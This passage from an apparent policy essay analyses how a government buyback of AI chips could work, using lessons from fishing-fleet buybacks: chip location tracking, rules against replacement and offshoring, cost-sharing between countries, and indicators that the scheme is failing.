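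The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version of the text, accepts several kinds of check, including on-site audits, company certifications and signals between a chip and a trusted server. The signal method uses the time a reply takes to limit how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes a round trip in 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This can show which country a chip is probably in but not what it is doing, and a disconnected chip can't reply.

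The industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could comply. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at the time, probably 1% or less of those in use.

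A buyback would need more than these rules provide. The act would cover chips sent abroad, while most AI computing capacity is in the United States. It would also provide a way to locate chips, but not to switch off diverted ones. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. With such a system, the government could enforce a buyback directly by not renewing the licences of chips it had paid to retire. However, the government, or anyone who broke into the system, could also shut down lawful data centres.

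### How capacity comes back

The reasons for buying AI chips remain after a buyback. Squires and colleagues conclude that the gains from a fishing buyback last only if something limits later investment. Capacity could return after an AI buyback in four ways, and each needs its own rule.

**New purchases** are the fastest way for capacity to return. At its October 2026 rate, Nvidia sells $100 billion of data-centre hardware in about twelve weeks, so a government that spent that much buying back new chips could see them replaced within a quarter. The rule would ban sellers and their affiliates from buying replacements. It should take effect before the first payment, so that sellers can't spend the money on new chips. If the government wants to let owners replace chips that wear out, it could issue a permit for each new chip and require proof that an old one is gone.

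**More efficient chips** can get around a rule that counts units. An owner who replaces 1,000 old chips with 1,000 that train three times as fast obeys a one-for-one rule but triples its capacity. A salmon buyback in British Columbia handled a similar problem by matching tonnage. An owner who wanted a larger boat had to buy a second licensed one, so that the two old boats together were at least as big as the new one. Under an equivalent rule for training speed, the chip owner could install only 333 new chips. The government would need to test each new chip's training speed rather than rely on its H100-equivalent rating.

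**Better training methods** let developers do more with the chips they have left, and a buyback cannot take back a method that everyone knows. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to hold capability steady. After a little over four years it would reach 10²², the level below which the international drafts require no reporting. The government would then have to monitor clusters much smaller than 16 H100s. Restricting research would slow this, but the restrictions are hard to enforce. Paying in instalments could help a little, since a company that kept developing banned methods would lose its remaining payments.

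An American developer could surrender its chips and **move its work abroad** by renting others in a foreign data centre, so the ban and the payment contract should both cover all the computing a company uses anywhere. US rules on China already try to close a similar gap. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department announced a remote-access rule in November 2026 because companies could get round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The same month, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A training ban would also need cloud companies to check who their customers are and report large jobs.

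### Paying owners in several countries

When Italy bought out boats that caught swordfish with drift nets in the Mediterranean, other countries' fleets grew to take their place. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint halt by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

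A Japanese-led buyback of Pacific tuna boats did better than Italy's, although some countries outside it still expanded their fleets. Squires and colleagues attribute part of its potential to Japan's position as the main market for sashimi-grade fish, since a boat shut out of that market would struggle to make a profit. They conclude that every country must stand to gain by joining and lose by staying out. For AI, the obvious penalty is to stop selling chips to countries that don't join, though that would put less pressure on China, which makes some of its own. The reward could be guaranteed access to computing for permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues also propose.

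Countries that join should use the same price list and reference date, as the Australian states did. If the United States paid $12,000 for a used H100 and Canada paid $17,500, owners would ship their chips to Canada. Changes in exchange rates could reopen the gap, so countries would need to fix one rate for the whole scheme or adjust the list often. They should also share a register of serial numbers, so that nobody could collect payment for the same chip twice.

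The simplest way to divide the bill is for each country to pay for the chips on its territory. If governments paid only for lost training uses, the world total would be $115–150 billion. China would pay roughly $12–15 billion, and all countries other than the United States and China would together pay about $21–27 billion. The United States and China could cover much of the cost for poorer members, since those two would gain most from the ban working. Countries with few data centres might also want permission to add some capacity for running existing models, much as fishing agreements leave coastal states room to expand their fleets.

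Instalments could also help governments hold each other to the agreement. The United States and China could each release a year's payments only after inspecting the other's surrendered chips. But owners' payments would then depend on a foreign government's behaviour, and a company that had kept its side of the contract should still be paid if the agreement collapsed.

### Signs of failure in the first year

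| What officials might see | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Owners have accounted for less than about 90% of the baseline by the deadline | Widespread hiding, or bad sales records |
| A few buyers hold most of the missing chips | One or more secret clusters |
| Nearly all surrendered chips are old models | A price too low for newer ones |
| Illegal sellers get more than the official price, and the gap is widening | Demand from buyers who still want to train |
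| Sellers or their affiliates order new chips | A replacement ban with gaps |
| Chip shipments to countries outside the scheme rise sharply | Training work moving abroad |
| New models trained below the ceiling match recent frontier models | A ceiling that better methods have made too high |
| The industry charge raises less than the instalments due | A shrinking industry, or a badly chosen tax base |

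If owners hand in few chips in the first few months, that is weak evidence that they won't comply, because many wait until near the deadline, as owners did in Australia's buyback. A cluster of missing chips is more urgent, and officials should start looking for it as soon as the records show a gap.
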